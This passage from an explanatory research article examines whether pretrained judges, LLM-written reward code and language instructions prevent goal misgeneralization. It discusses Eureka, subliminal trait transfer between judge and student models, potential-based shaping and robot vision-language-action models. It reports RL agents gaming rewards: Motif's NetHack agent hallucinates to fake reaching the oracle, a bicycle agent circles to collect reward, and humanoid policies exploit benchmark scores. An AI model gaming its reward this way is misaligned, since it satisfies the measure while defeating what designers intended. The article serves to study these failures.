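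An agent also will not necessarily use the information it has about its reward. In the coloured-sphere experiment in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), the agent kept following an "anti-expert" even though it could observe the penalties it was getting. The guide had always been right during training, so the agent had probably never had to respond to penalties by no longer following it.

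Kim and colleagues did more to make their agent use the signal, by requiring the network to predict the return as well as the expert's actions. The signals also differ. CLIP's score changes at every step and can show whether the agent is getting closer, whereas a penalty for visiting the wrong sphere comes after the mistake and doesn't show which sphere was right.

An agent that consults a reward model during deployment also depends on that model being accurate in that setting. A robot guided by Robometer's scores, for example, would get little help in choosing the right drawer.

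### What changes when the policy is already pretrained?

A pretrained policy already has a concept of a coin, so the reward only has to make behaviour that involves coins more likely, which may take very few bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* uses this to explain why language models can improve a lot in as few as ten steps of reinforcement learning.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured what a pretrained model can learn this way. They trained a small language model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and each answer's reward counts relative to the others. For comparison, they trained the same model by supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers. The training data contained secrets that the model could not work out from the question, such as a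 random two-digit code for a fictional user.

If the model gives the correct code a probability $p$, it needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode it. A code drawn at random from a set of $N$ possibilities takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so the amount the model has stored is

$$m = \max\left(0,\; \log_2 N + \log_2 p\right).$$

Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, and GRPO stored none. The most frequent codes each appeared 64 times in the training data. During GRPO training, the model made 1,536 guesses at each of these codes and got at most ten right. The average number of bits needed to encode one of them fell only from 9.1 to 8.9, still more than the 6.6 needed for a random two-digit number.

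The results were different for adding three-digit numbers, which the model could already do correctly 77% of the time. GRPO raised this to 94%, about the same as supervised fine-tuning, but the model stored only about 57 bits specific to the training examples, compared with 193 under supervised fine-tuning. Here the model usually wrote the right answer itself, and rewarding an answer strengthens all of its digits. The one-bit limit on what a reward reveals does not limit how much of the model's own output the reward can strengthen.

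If concepts behave like these answers, a judge can strengthen a concept that a policy already uses but cannot easily give it a new one. Suppose a language model controls the character in CoinRun and sometimes reasons that it should get the coin. A reward for success would strengthen this reasoning. But if the coin is always at the end of the level, the reward would equally strengthen reasoning that the character should keep going right, or reasoning about what the judge will approve of.

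A pretrained policy might still do better than one trained from scratch, for instance because it is more likely to represent coins than walls. But if it also went to the coin when trained on a hand-written reward, the improvement would be due to its own pretraining, not the reward model.

### Do traits pass from a judge to the model it trains?

When the judge and the policy are both language models, they can share habits and preferences as well as a concept of the task. Several recent studies have found one model's traits in another model that it trained or judged.

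In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges that favour models trained on related data. They trained one copy of a student model on answers by GPT-4o and another on answers by Gemini 1.5, then had both of these larger models judge the two students. If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives student $i$, they compared each student's win rate from its own teacher with the average over both judges:

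$$\frac{W_{ii} - \tfrac12 (W_{ii} + W_{ij})}{\tfrac12 (W_{ii}+W_{ij})}$$

For example, a student that wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as the judge and 40% with the other judge would score 20%. The score averaged 23.6% across the two students and two benchmarks. It fell to 5.2% when the larger models only chose the better answer from each pair, and the students trained on these choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more likely. The 5.2% figure is the relevant one for rewards, because the students that averaged 23.6% were copying text.

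The students seem to have picked up mostly style. When Li and colleagues used another model to remove the style from the students' answers while keeping the meaning, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had a similar effect. A student can learn to write bullet points in a way its judge scores highly without taking on any goal that the judge would pursue in a new situation.

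Subliminal learning is stranger. In the original experiments, a model told to love cats wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, asked whether a judge could have this effect without writing anything. The student, a neutral copy of the open model Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge was another copy of the same model, and its score for a list $c$ was

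$$\Delta s(c) = \log p(c \mid \text{"you love cats"}) - \log p(c \mid \text{neutral prompt}).$$

The student then trained with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring list to the lowest-scoring one. In multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal, its preference for cats rose by 5.5 points compared with a control. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the student learned to prefer the lowest-scoring list, its preference for cats fell by 7.9 points. This reversal is good evidence that the labels caused the change. The results were less consistent for other animals, and the effect was weakest for pandas.

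Subtracting the neutral score makes the trait more prominent than it would be in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the judge's whole score counts and most of it has nothing to do with cats. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) therefore trained two small language models with standard GRPO on the full scores. The students wrote lists of invented words or numbers. In the main experiments, the judge was the student's own starting model, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal, and the reward was the log-probability it assigned to the list. Kim and Choi compared each student with an otherwise identical one whose judge preferred a different animal.

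They explain the effect with the first step of training. Let $B$ measure how much more likely the student is to name elephants than tigers as its favourite. One update changes it by approximately

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A(c_i)\,k(c_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A(c_i)$ is the standardized score of list $c_i$, and $k(c_i)$ is how much the list's probability rises when the student's weights move towards favouring elephants. The trait passes on if the lists that the judge scores highly for its own accidental reasons happen to be linked to elephants inside the student's network. For invented words, the judge tended to favour strings that shared letters with its animal's name. For numbers, the difference lay in how large they were.

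Kim and Choi could test 46 combinations of student, judge, animals and list type, and the preference moved towards the judge's animal in 18 of them. The shifts were small. A fairly typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animal names by about 7% between the twins. They checked the students' actual answers in 12 combinations and found a change in two, which could be chance given the number of tests.

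A further experiment shows that the judge's preference caused the transfer. Kim and Choi split the reward into the part both judges agreed on and the part where they differed. When the students were trained with only the shared part, their policies changed as much as before, but the transfer disappeared in both combinations tested.

However, the students were probably not learning to like what the judge liked. Telling the judge that it hated an animal left many of its preferences among number lists unchanged, apparently because mentioning the animal mattered more than the attitude towards it. Of six combinations tested with different prompts, transfer occurred in five when the prompt said the judge loved the animal, three when it said the judge hated the animal, and two when it merely mentioned having read about the animal.

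The effect also depended on the two models being closely related. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family or was a larger model from the student's own family. These judges had animal preferences too, but theirs favoured different lists. CLIP and a newly initialized game-playing network have even less in common, so there is little reason to expect this kind of transfer between them.

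Kim and Choi also tried judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, traits closer to a safety concern. By the end of training, the student's description of its own manner had shifted in six of the 12 combinations, but in two of those six it had shifted away from the manner the judge favored. When students chose between descriptions, their choices moved toward the judge's preference by at most one percentage point. These results are a reason to check judges for unwanted traits, especially when a company uses a model to judge copies of itself. They do not offer a reliable way to give a policy the right goal, since even the direction of the effect is hard to control.

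Subliminal learning from text can be much stronger, but it is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on training only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. In one experiment, the student named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) as in training, but in only 13% without it. A preference that mostly disappears without the system prompt is a poor candidate for a learned goal, though transfer through a judge's scores may not share this weakness.

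## Can reward code written by a language model plant new proxy goals?

When a language model writes reward code, the code determines which intermediate steps earn reward, though the model does not score the agent's behaviour itself, as a judge does. A shaping term that seems helpful and harmless may reward a proxy far more often than it rewards the intended goal.

Reward code written by a language model could plausibly plant a proxy goal, but reading the code is a poor way to find out whether it has. Two programs that describe different goals can train exactly the same policy. A theorem establishes which reward-shaping terms leave the best policy unchanged, but it doesn't establish which policy the agent will learn.

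### How Eureka writes and revises a reward

Eureka dates from 2023, and most later systems are variations on it. Ma and colleagues describe the task as a search for the reward program $R$ that maximises

$$F(\mathcal{A}_M(R)),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that results from training on $R$ in environment $M$, and $F$ is a fitness function that scores the policy. A program therefore counts as good if it produces a high-scoring policy, whether or not it describes the task accurately.

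GPT-4 first gets a description of the task and the source code of the environment, with any existing reward removed. It writes 16 reward programs, and the system trains a policy on each. GPT-4 then gets the best program back, along with a log of how $F$ and each term of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new programs. A run lasts five rounds. Ma and colleagues did five runs per task, so each task had up to 400 programs.

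In one round of a simulated humanoid running task, GPT-4's program rewarded forward velocity and an upright posture. In the log, the velocity term climbed from about 1 to about 200 while the posture term stayed near 3.3. In response, GPT-4 rescaled both terms and added a penalty for using energy, and the fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When GPT-4 received only the fitness score, without this term-by-term feedback, the average score across the humanoid task and eight similar ones fell by 28.6%.

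The human-written rewards in the comparison came from the researchers who had designed the tasks. Eureka's rewards matched or beat them on 24 of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. For the humanoid's group of tasks, the paper reports a normalised score,

$$\frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{Sparse}}{\lvert \text{Human} - \text{Sparse} \rvert},$$

where each name stands for the fitness of a policy trained on that reward, and "Sparse" means training directly on $F$. The training settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. On the other hand, Eureka could try hundreds of programs and keep whichever scored best on $F$, and $F$ also decided the final comparison. The result is good evidence that a language model with a reliable measure of success and plenty of simulation can find better training signals than experts wrote. It is much weaker evidence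 that the model knew better what the designers wanted.

That knowledge came mostly from the benchmark's hand-written $F$. For a cabinet task, $F$ checks whether the drawer is open past a fixed point. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such a measure may not fully match human intent. In another experiment with the humanoid, they replaced $F$ with a person's written comments on how the robot was running. A large majority of 20 users preferred the resulting gait, which was a bit slower, to the one from the original search.

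The generated rewards were often only weakly correlated with the human-written ones, even on the same training steps. One program for opening the drawer had a correlation of −0.30 with the human reward, yet its gain over Sparse was about 12 times the human reward's gain. So a reward can be very useful for training even if it doesn't match what an expert would have rewarded.

### What the search overlooks

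Eureka measures $F$ in the environment where the policy trains. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of that environment, a policy that goes to the coin and one that runs to the right get the same score, so the search has no basis for selecting the reward program that produced the coin-seeking policy.

The revision step could even remove the part of a program that distinguishes the two goals. Eureka's prompt allows GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or discard a term that hardly changes during training. This is sensible for faster learning, and in the humanoid task GPT-4 dropped a term that had been zero throughout. Suppose a program for CoinRun included a penalty for reaching the end of the level without the coin. This never happens in the original levels, so the penalty would always be zero and GPT-4 might well discard it. The policy trained in those levels would be unaffected, but the program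 would be worse for anyone who reused it in levels with the coin elsewhere.

Engineers could avoid some of this by measuring $F$ in distinguishing situations. Since $F$ scores the trained policy and not the program, the search would then favour rewards that lead to the intended goal. But those situations would no longer provide an independent test.

### Eureka's successors

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, puts 14 such methods into a common framework and compares six of them with equal amounts of training. REvolve, a 2025 method that evolves several groups of programs side by side, did best overall, and most other differences were inconclusive. The researchers also tested 30 design choices. Only four clearly helped, and these were simple, such as summarising the feedback.

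The basic loop has therefore changed less than the models that run it. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses a version of the loop as a baseline, with GPT-6 Astra and only two rounds of two programs each. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the search as a tree so it can return to earlier programs.

A bigger change is to do without $F$. In *RDA* (2026), a vision-language model looks at images of the trained policy, rates whether it completed the task and diagnoses what went wrong. *Bird's-Eye* introduces an improved version, ERA-U. Without using benchmark scores to choose its rewards, ERA-U outranked every earlier method except REvolve. But its design was chosen using benchmark scores on four tasks, so the human-written measure still had some influence.

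They also checked whether high scores meant good behaviour. Two of them watched videos of trained policies and rated how fully each completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on a set of robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks where a robot assists a patient and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. Of 67 humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies, which hopped facing backwards or rocked in place, earned about as much. In one assistance task, a high-scoring robot scratched a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

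The study is small, with two raters, but its worst examples are hard to dispute. They are cases of outer misspecification in rewards that people wrote. A better search over reward code makes such errors more dangerous because it is better at finding policies that exploit them.

Generated shaping terms can also introduce errors. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write extra rewards for agents in small grid worlds. In a room with lava, adding a reward written in one attempt lowered the average success rate from 64% to 38%. Their audit found two common faults. Some programs let the agent accumulate shaping rewards without finishing the task, and in others the model had misunderstood the environment's interface. Detecting these faults and asking for a revision helped a lot on some tasks. In a task with a key and a locked door, success reached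 98%, compared with 2% without shaping. But when the first prompt included the same warnings, revision made no clear difference. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that each added shaping term gives a policy one more thing to exploit.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Badly shaped rewards long predate language models. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius, collecting the reward on each lap.

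Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. Give every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that might stand for how promising the state is, and add the discounted change in potential to the original reward $R$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that a policy is optimal under $R'$ if and only if it is optimal under $R$. This holds even if the potential is inaccurate. The bicycle would lose as much reward riding away from the goal as it had gained riding toward it, so circling would gain it nothing.

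Adding up the shaping terms over an attempt of $T$ steps shows why this works and where it can fail. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy has the same starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$, but the final potential can differ because policies can end in different states. When attempts end, the theorem therefore requires the potential to be zero in every terminal state. Shaping then changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the ranking of all policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, a shaping term of any other form may make a suboptimal policy optimal.

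Reward code from language models usually lacks this guarantee. Eureka doesn't prompt for this form, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* states that its generated rewards don't follow it.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use a pretrained model in a way that keeps the guarantee. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images, and they fit a scoring function to its preferences, as RL-VLM-F does. They use this function only as a potential, mapped to the range from 0 to 0.9 and set to zero in terminal states. The environment still gives a reward of 1 for success, and the agent loses at most 0.9 of potential on reaching the goal, so success always earns at least 0.1. If the model's preferences are wrong, the agent may learn more slowly, but the best policy stays the same.

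This is a good safeguard against the kind of failure seen with the bicycle. However, the theorem compares policies by their return and does not predict which one training will find. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the choice of potential as a way to bias the learner, and notes that the speed of learning depends on that choice. For some algorithms, adding a potential has the same effect as setting the agent's initial estimates of future reward to that potential. A potential can therefore make the agent favor one of two equally rewarded goals early in training.

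### Two programs in a corridor

A small example shows the difference between what the code describes and what the agent learns. A corridor has cells numbered 0 to 10. In training, a coin worth a reward of 1 is always in cell 10. The agent can see where the coin is. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the coin or cell 10, and later rewards are not discounted.

A language model writes two versions of the reward. Code A adds 0.3 for every cell the agent moves right and subtracts 0.3 for every cell it moves left. Code B adds 0.3 for every cell the agent moves closer to the coin and subtracts 0.3 for every cell it moves further away.

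With the coin in cell 10, moving one cell right always brings the agent one cell closer to the coin. The two programs therefore give the same reward on every training transition, so they produce the same policy if training starts from the same weights and uses the same random numbers.

Now test the policy with the start in cell 5 and the coin in cell 3. The total reward for going straight to either place is:

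| Reward program | Go to the coin | Go to the right end |
|---|---|---|
| Code A | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Code B | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | −1.5 |
| Code A with potential 0 in terminal states | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 | 1.5 |

Code A is misspecified because it gives a higher reward for ignoring the coin, while Code B gives a higher reward for collecting it, as intended. Suppose the trained policy runs to the right. Under Langosco and colleagues' criterion, this is reward misspecification if the engineers used Code A, because the behaviour scores well on the training reward, and goal misgeneralization if they used Code B, because the behaviour scores badly. The network and its behaviour are the same in both cases, so the diagnosis depends on a program that the policy no longer uses.

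The third row shows that meeting the theorem's condition can correct how a program ranks outcomes without changing the policy it trains. In training, Code A is a proper potential-based reward with $\Phi(x) = 0.3\,(x - 10)$, which is zero in cell 10, the only place where an attempt ends. Moving the coin makes cell 3 a terminal state too, and the potential there is −2.1, so the guarantee no longer holds. Setting that potential to zero repairs the program, and the coin then scores higher by exactly 1, its true value. (Code B also violates the condition in the test, because its potential at the right end is −2.1, but that error happens to favour the coin.) The repaired program ranks the outcomes correctly wherever the coin is, but in training it gives exactly the same rewards as Code A, so it trains the same policy.

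All three programs might encourage the proxy more than a plain reward for the coin would. An agent that crosses the corridor earns 3 points for moving right, in small amounts along the way, and 1 point for the coin. If frequent reward makes a proxy easier to learn, as Langosco and colleagues expect, even a correct program can plant one. An experiment could check this by training some agents with the shaping term and others without it, then comparing their choices when the coin is in cell 3.

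In Eureka's humanoid task, GPT-4's program rewards forward velocity, while the fitness function measures the change in distance at each step, presumably distance to a target. In the copy of the environment included in the software package Rofunc, the target is fixed 1,000 units straight ahead, so running forward and approaching the target are almost the same thing. They would conflict if someone moved the target behind the robot. The task description is only to make the humanoid run as fast as possible and doesn't mention a target, so it is unclear which of the two the designers would have wanted.

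### Motif and the imaginary oracle

A language model's reward can also cause trouble when engineers add it to a reward that already exists. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, studied this in NetHack, a difficult game of dungeon exploration. Their method does not generate code. Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, compares pairs of short messages from the game, such as "The door opens.", and the researchers fit a reward to its preferences. The agent trains on this reward alone or on a weighted sum,

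$$r = \alpha_1\, r_{\text{language model}} + \alpha_2\, r_{\text{task}}.$$

Surprisingly, an agent trained only on the language model's reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It also behaved more like a human player. It killed its own pet in 33% of games, compared with 99% for the agent trained on the score, because killing the pet earns points.

In the hardest task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. The task reward was 50 for reaching the oracle and nothing otherwise. With the two rewards combined, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time. Nobody had previously reported meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

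But the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations in NetHack. Then it found another monster and stayed near it without attacking. Monsters keep changing their appearance while the agent is hallucinating, and if one looked like the oracle, the environment's check counted the task as complete.

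Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition: two rewards lead to acceptable behaviour separately but not together. An agent trained on the task reward alone never found the trick, apparently because it lacked the skills to survive that long. The agent learned those skills from the language model's reward, and the task reward made it worthwhile to use them this way. When the prompt was reworded to mean nearly the same thing, the agent instead learned to go down the dungeon to look for the real oracle.

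### Misspecification or misgeneralization?

Motif's hallucinating agent earned the full task reward by exploiting an error in the hand-written check for the oracle, which is reward hacking. It did this in the environment where it trained, so there was no distribution shift and this is not goal misgeneralization. The language model's reward did not create the error, but it made the agent capable of exploiting it.

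Further evidence comes from correcting the reward and training again in the same environment. Klissarov and colleagues closed the loophole by making the check count only when the agent was not hallucinating. Agents trained on the same combination of rewards could then solve the task as intended, although less often.

The same test gives the opposite result in the corridor. Replacing Code A with Code B corrects a real error, but it changes nothing about the policy as long as the coin stays in cell 10. The levels have to change as well:

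| Reward program | Coin always in cell 10 | Coin often elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Code A | Either goal earns full reward | Running right earns more in many levels |
| Code B | Either goal earns full reward | Going to the coin earns more |

If engineers vary the coin's position but keep Code A, they will probably strengthen the agent's tendency to run right. If they correct the code but leave the coin's position fixed, they will get the same policy again. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that misspecification and misgeneralization can occur together, and a policy trained on Code A is a simple example of how fixing only one can fail.

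Code does have an advantage over a judge here, because an engineer can run it on situations that never came up in training. In *LARG², Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (Perez, Proux and colleagues, 2023), a language model wrote tests for its own reward functions, checking for instance that the reward was positive or negative where it should be. A similar test with the coin in cell 3 would reveal the flaw in Code A in a fraction of a second. To find out which goal the agent has learned, the engineer would still have to put the trained policy in that corridor and see which way it goes.

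## Does training on many goals stated in language remove proxy goals?

The agent in the corridor had only one task, so a habit of running right could earn full reward in every training attempt. Engineers could make such habits useless by giving an agent many tasks stated in words, such as "collect the coin", "go to the left wall" and "stand next to the lamp". Writing a reward function by hand for every task would be slow, but a pretrained reward may need only a new sentence. The policy also receives the sentence as input, so it can respond to each task differently.

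If $n$ tasks come up equally often and no single behaviour completes two of them, a policy that ignores its instruction succeeds in at most $1/n$ of its attempts. That is 10% with ten tasks and 0.1% with a thousand, so training would strongly discourage a policy that always runs to the right.

But a policy can also use its instruction wrongly, by learning that a word stands for the place where an object usually is rather than for the object. Recent robot models often do this, even after training on many tasks. More training of the same kind doesn't seem to fix it, but moving the objects around independently of the instructions helps a great deal.

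### Is a goal less ambiguous in words?

Starace argued for the remedy in *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. The thesis attributes goal misgeneralization to causal confusion, in which a learner mistakes something that accompanies a cause for the cause itself. Engineers can try to break such correlations by varying the training data, but they may not notice all of them. Starace therefore focused on how people specify the task.

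The argument uses entropy, the average amount of information needed to pick out one possibility. Let $N$ be the task the designer has in mind, $N_R$ its expression as a reward and $N_L$ its expression in natural language. For the same engineering effort, Starace expects

$$H(N_R) < H(N_L) \le H(N).$$

A reward is a single number, so several different tasks can produce the same rewards. A sentence can name an action, a colour and an object separately, and new sentences can recombine them to describe new tasks. A policy that receives the sentence should therefore be less likely to confuse the intended task with another that produces the same rewards.

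This is plausible as a claim about what a designer can express, but a policy that starts from random weights has not learned any English. The word "key" is an arbitrary symbol to such a policy, and training gives the word whatever meaning is enough to earn the reward. A pretrained policy starts with a better representation of the word's meaning, but training may still not require the policy to use that meaning.

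Some evidence suggests that language helps agents generalize. In *Is Feedback All You Need?*, McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023) trained agents on recorded attempts in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions. Text feedback on progress and mistakes improved the agents' performance in unfamiliar situations, such as finding a yellow box after training on yellow keys and green boxes. However, the tests did not include cases where the intended goal conflicted with a proxy that had worked in training.

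Dorn et al. (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied an environment where instructions could specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no apparent reason. Dorn et al. suggest that subtle features of the environment act as an unstated instruction. If so, a more detailed instruction reduces ambiguity only about what it mentions.

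### Three objects in three corners

Imagine a room with a key in one corner, a ball in another and a box in a third. The agent starts in the middle, the instruction names one of the objects, and a flawless judge gives a reward of 1 if the agent goes straight to it. During training, each object is always in its own corner. Three possible policies would earn these average rewards:

| Policy | Objects in their usual corners | Objects shuffled at random |
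|---|---|---|
| Always go to the key's usual corner | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Go to the corner that the word stands for | 1 | 1/3 |
| Go to the named object | 1 | 1 |

Training on three goals penalizes the policy that ignores its instruction, but not the policy that maps each word to a corner, because that policy earns full reward on all three instructions. After the objects are shuffled, it succeeds only when the named object happens to be in its usual corner.

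Adding objects doesn't change this. With a thousand objects, each in its own place, the policy needs a longer list of words and places but still earns full reward. That list might be harder to learn than the single rule "go to the named object", especially for a policy that already knows the words. Variety could then favour the intended goal even though the reward does not, but this has to be tested by experiment.

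Occasional shuffling barely lowers the word-to-corner policy's reward. If the engineers shuffle the objects in a share $\alpha$ of attempts, the policy earns $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}\alpha$ on average, which is about 0.993 when $\alpha$ is 1%. Ordinary training may not be precise enough to correct so small a loss.

The objects also have to move independently. If the engineers only rotate the whole arrangement, the agent can find the key and work out from it which corner holds the ball, without learning what a ball looks like.

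### What robots do when the objects move

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. Engineers usually build one by training a pretrained vision-language model to imitate recorded demonstrations. Most of the evidence therefore comes from imitation rather than rewards, but the same ambiguity arises when a demonstration fits two goals, because it doesn't show which one is intended.

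Many of these models succeed in over 90% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The LIBERO-PRO benchmark breaks the correlations in those tasks. As *APT* (2026) explains, one test swaps the objects' positions but keeps the instruction, and another keeps the scene but changes which object the instruction names. A model that repeats a movement from training fails both tests.

Sometimes even the $1/n$ argument fails, because a policy can infer the task from the scene. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that received them. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) made changes such as replacing a request for alphabet soup with one for the tomato sauce in the same scene, and the models still tended to carry out the original task. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes the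 same tendency.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated the influence of the scene from that of the words. They tested six models and recorded where the robot's gripper first closed. When they swapped the positions of the named object and another object, five models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the named object's old position. The exception, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

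They then kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. Three models ignored the new request and went where the scene's original task would have taken them. π0.5 and two related models usually went where the newly named object had been in training, so they were responding to the instruction, but in the same way as the word-to-corner policy.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found similar behaviour in π0.5 and in Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7. They altered the tasks and classified what π0.5 did in 381 attempts. It followed a behaviour from training in 69% of them, did roughly what the new task required in 27%, and moved incoherently in only 4%. Some of the tasks shared a scene, so a policy could not have learned them all while ignoring the instruction. When π0.5 was given a new request in that scene, it often performed one of the other tasks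 it had practised.

The robot was still competent. In nine attempts, Chen and colleagues swapped the named object with another and placed the other object 10 cm from the named object's old position. Each time, π0.5 adjusted its reach to follow the wrong object. This closely fits the pattern of goal misgeneralization, although the robot had learned from demonstrations instead of a reward.

A model can also learn to associate a colour word with a movement. In the training data for one task in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), "red" was paired with moving down. The researchers then recombined colours and positions for the test, in which GR00T-N1.6 had to choose between two objects. It chose correctly every time when the instruction gave a position, but only 5% of the time when it gave a colour. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model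 was consistently using the colour word in the wrong way.

In a small real-robot trial in *RoboFollow* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from training and 6 of 40 with new instructions about the same objects. The new tasks may also have been harder, so the trial is weaker evidence than the swaps.

### A policy can find the object and still go elsewhere

When Zhang and colleagues moved an object, π0.5's internal attention from the object's name to the image moved with it. This suggests that π0.5 still linked the name to the object after robot training. In some other models, these failures may occur because robot training destroys the concepts the model learned beforehand.

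They then tested whether this information affected the robot's movements. In π0.5, an instruction can influence the arm by first affecting how the model processes the image, or it can act directly on the part that produces movements. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn, using a slightly stricter count of successful reaches:

| Change to π0.5 | Reached the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
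| None | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The policy used the image to find the named object, but a direct association between words and places usually outweighed it. In the original scenes, the robot reached the right object in 199 of 200 attempts even with that association blocked. During training, the image and the association led to the same place, so the demonstrations didn't require the policy to favor the image.

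Zhang and colleagues also strengthened the influence of the image and cancelled that of the direct route, without further training. On one set of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 then reached the right object in 52.6% of attempts, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. The robot evidently had more skill than its usual behaviour showed. The correction did not help with the barbecue sauce, whose name the model did not reliably connect to the bottle.

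These results give less reason to hope that a pretrained policy will pursue the right goal because it already has the right concept. π0.5 could connect many names to the right objects, but in training it had also learned a shortcut that worked just as well.

### Would a correct reward fix it?

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this question. They used reinforcement learning to further train a version of π0.5 that had learned from demonstrations, rewarding success at the original tasks in the original scenes. Success during training rose from about 80% to 88%. On swapped objects and changed instructions, its success rates changed by at most four percentage points.

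They ran this only once for each model, and for a fairly short time. But the result is what we'd expect if the two goals earn the same reward in the training scenes. The robot could try movements that nobody had demonstrated, and the reward for success was correct, but neither gave it much reason to stop using the shortcut. The reward came from the simulator, but a perfect pretrained judge would have given the same reward.

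More demonstrations of the same kind didn't help either. Chen and colleagues trained models on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original demonstrations. Going from 25% to 100% barely changed success with swapped objects on three of the four task sets and lowered it on the fourth.

### The variety that helps

What did help was showing the robot the same instruction in scenes that required different movements. Chen and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm, using 400 demonstrations for each model. They gave one model 400 demonstrations in a single layout and the others the same number spread over four layouts. For one of these, they also paired demonstrations that shared an instruction but required different movements, and trained on both at once:

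| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar positions | 40/40 | 37/40 | 37/40 |
| New positions | 3/40 | 30/40 | 35/40 |
| New objects in new positions | 0/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |

Each case used the same number of demonstrations, so the improvement came from where the objects were. None of the new positions appeared in any training layout, so the robot had not just memorized four places instead of one.

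In simulation, mirroring or shifting the existing scenes and movements produced new demonstrations. Combined with pairing, these substantially raised average success, from 36% to 59% with swapped objects and from 21% to 28% with changed instructions, but many attempts still failed.

An early attempt, which mirrored the scenes from front to back, cut success on the ordinary tasks from 94% to 24%. Mirroring changed the movement the robot needed but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, which apparently made the correct movement hard to infer. To remove a shortcut, a new scene has to make the shortcut fail and contain a visible clue to what would succeed.

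Even well-chosen variety in training removes only the associations it breaks. In one set of tasks, which always involved a bowl, Chen and colleagues added demonstrations that changed where the bowl had to go. When they then asked for a new destination, the robot wrongly used the old one in 3 of 30 attempts, compared with 29 of 30 before. But when they named a different object, it still picked up the bowl, which had been correct in every demonstration.

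A method can improve results on one test without improving them on another. In *APT*, Zhang and colleagues pretrain the part of the model that produces movements. Their model reached the right object more often than π0.5 when the instruction changed (50.1% against 44.6%), but less often when the objects moved (54.9% against 62.6%).

### Why large collections still have gaps

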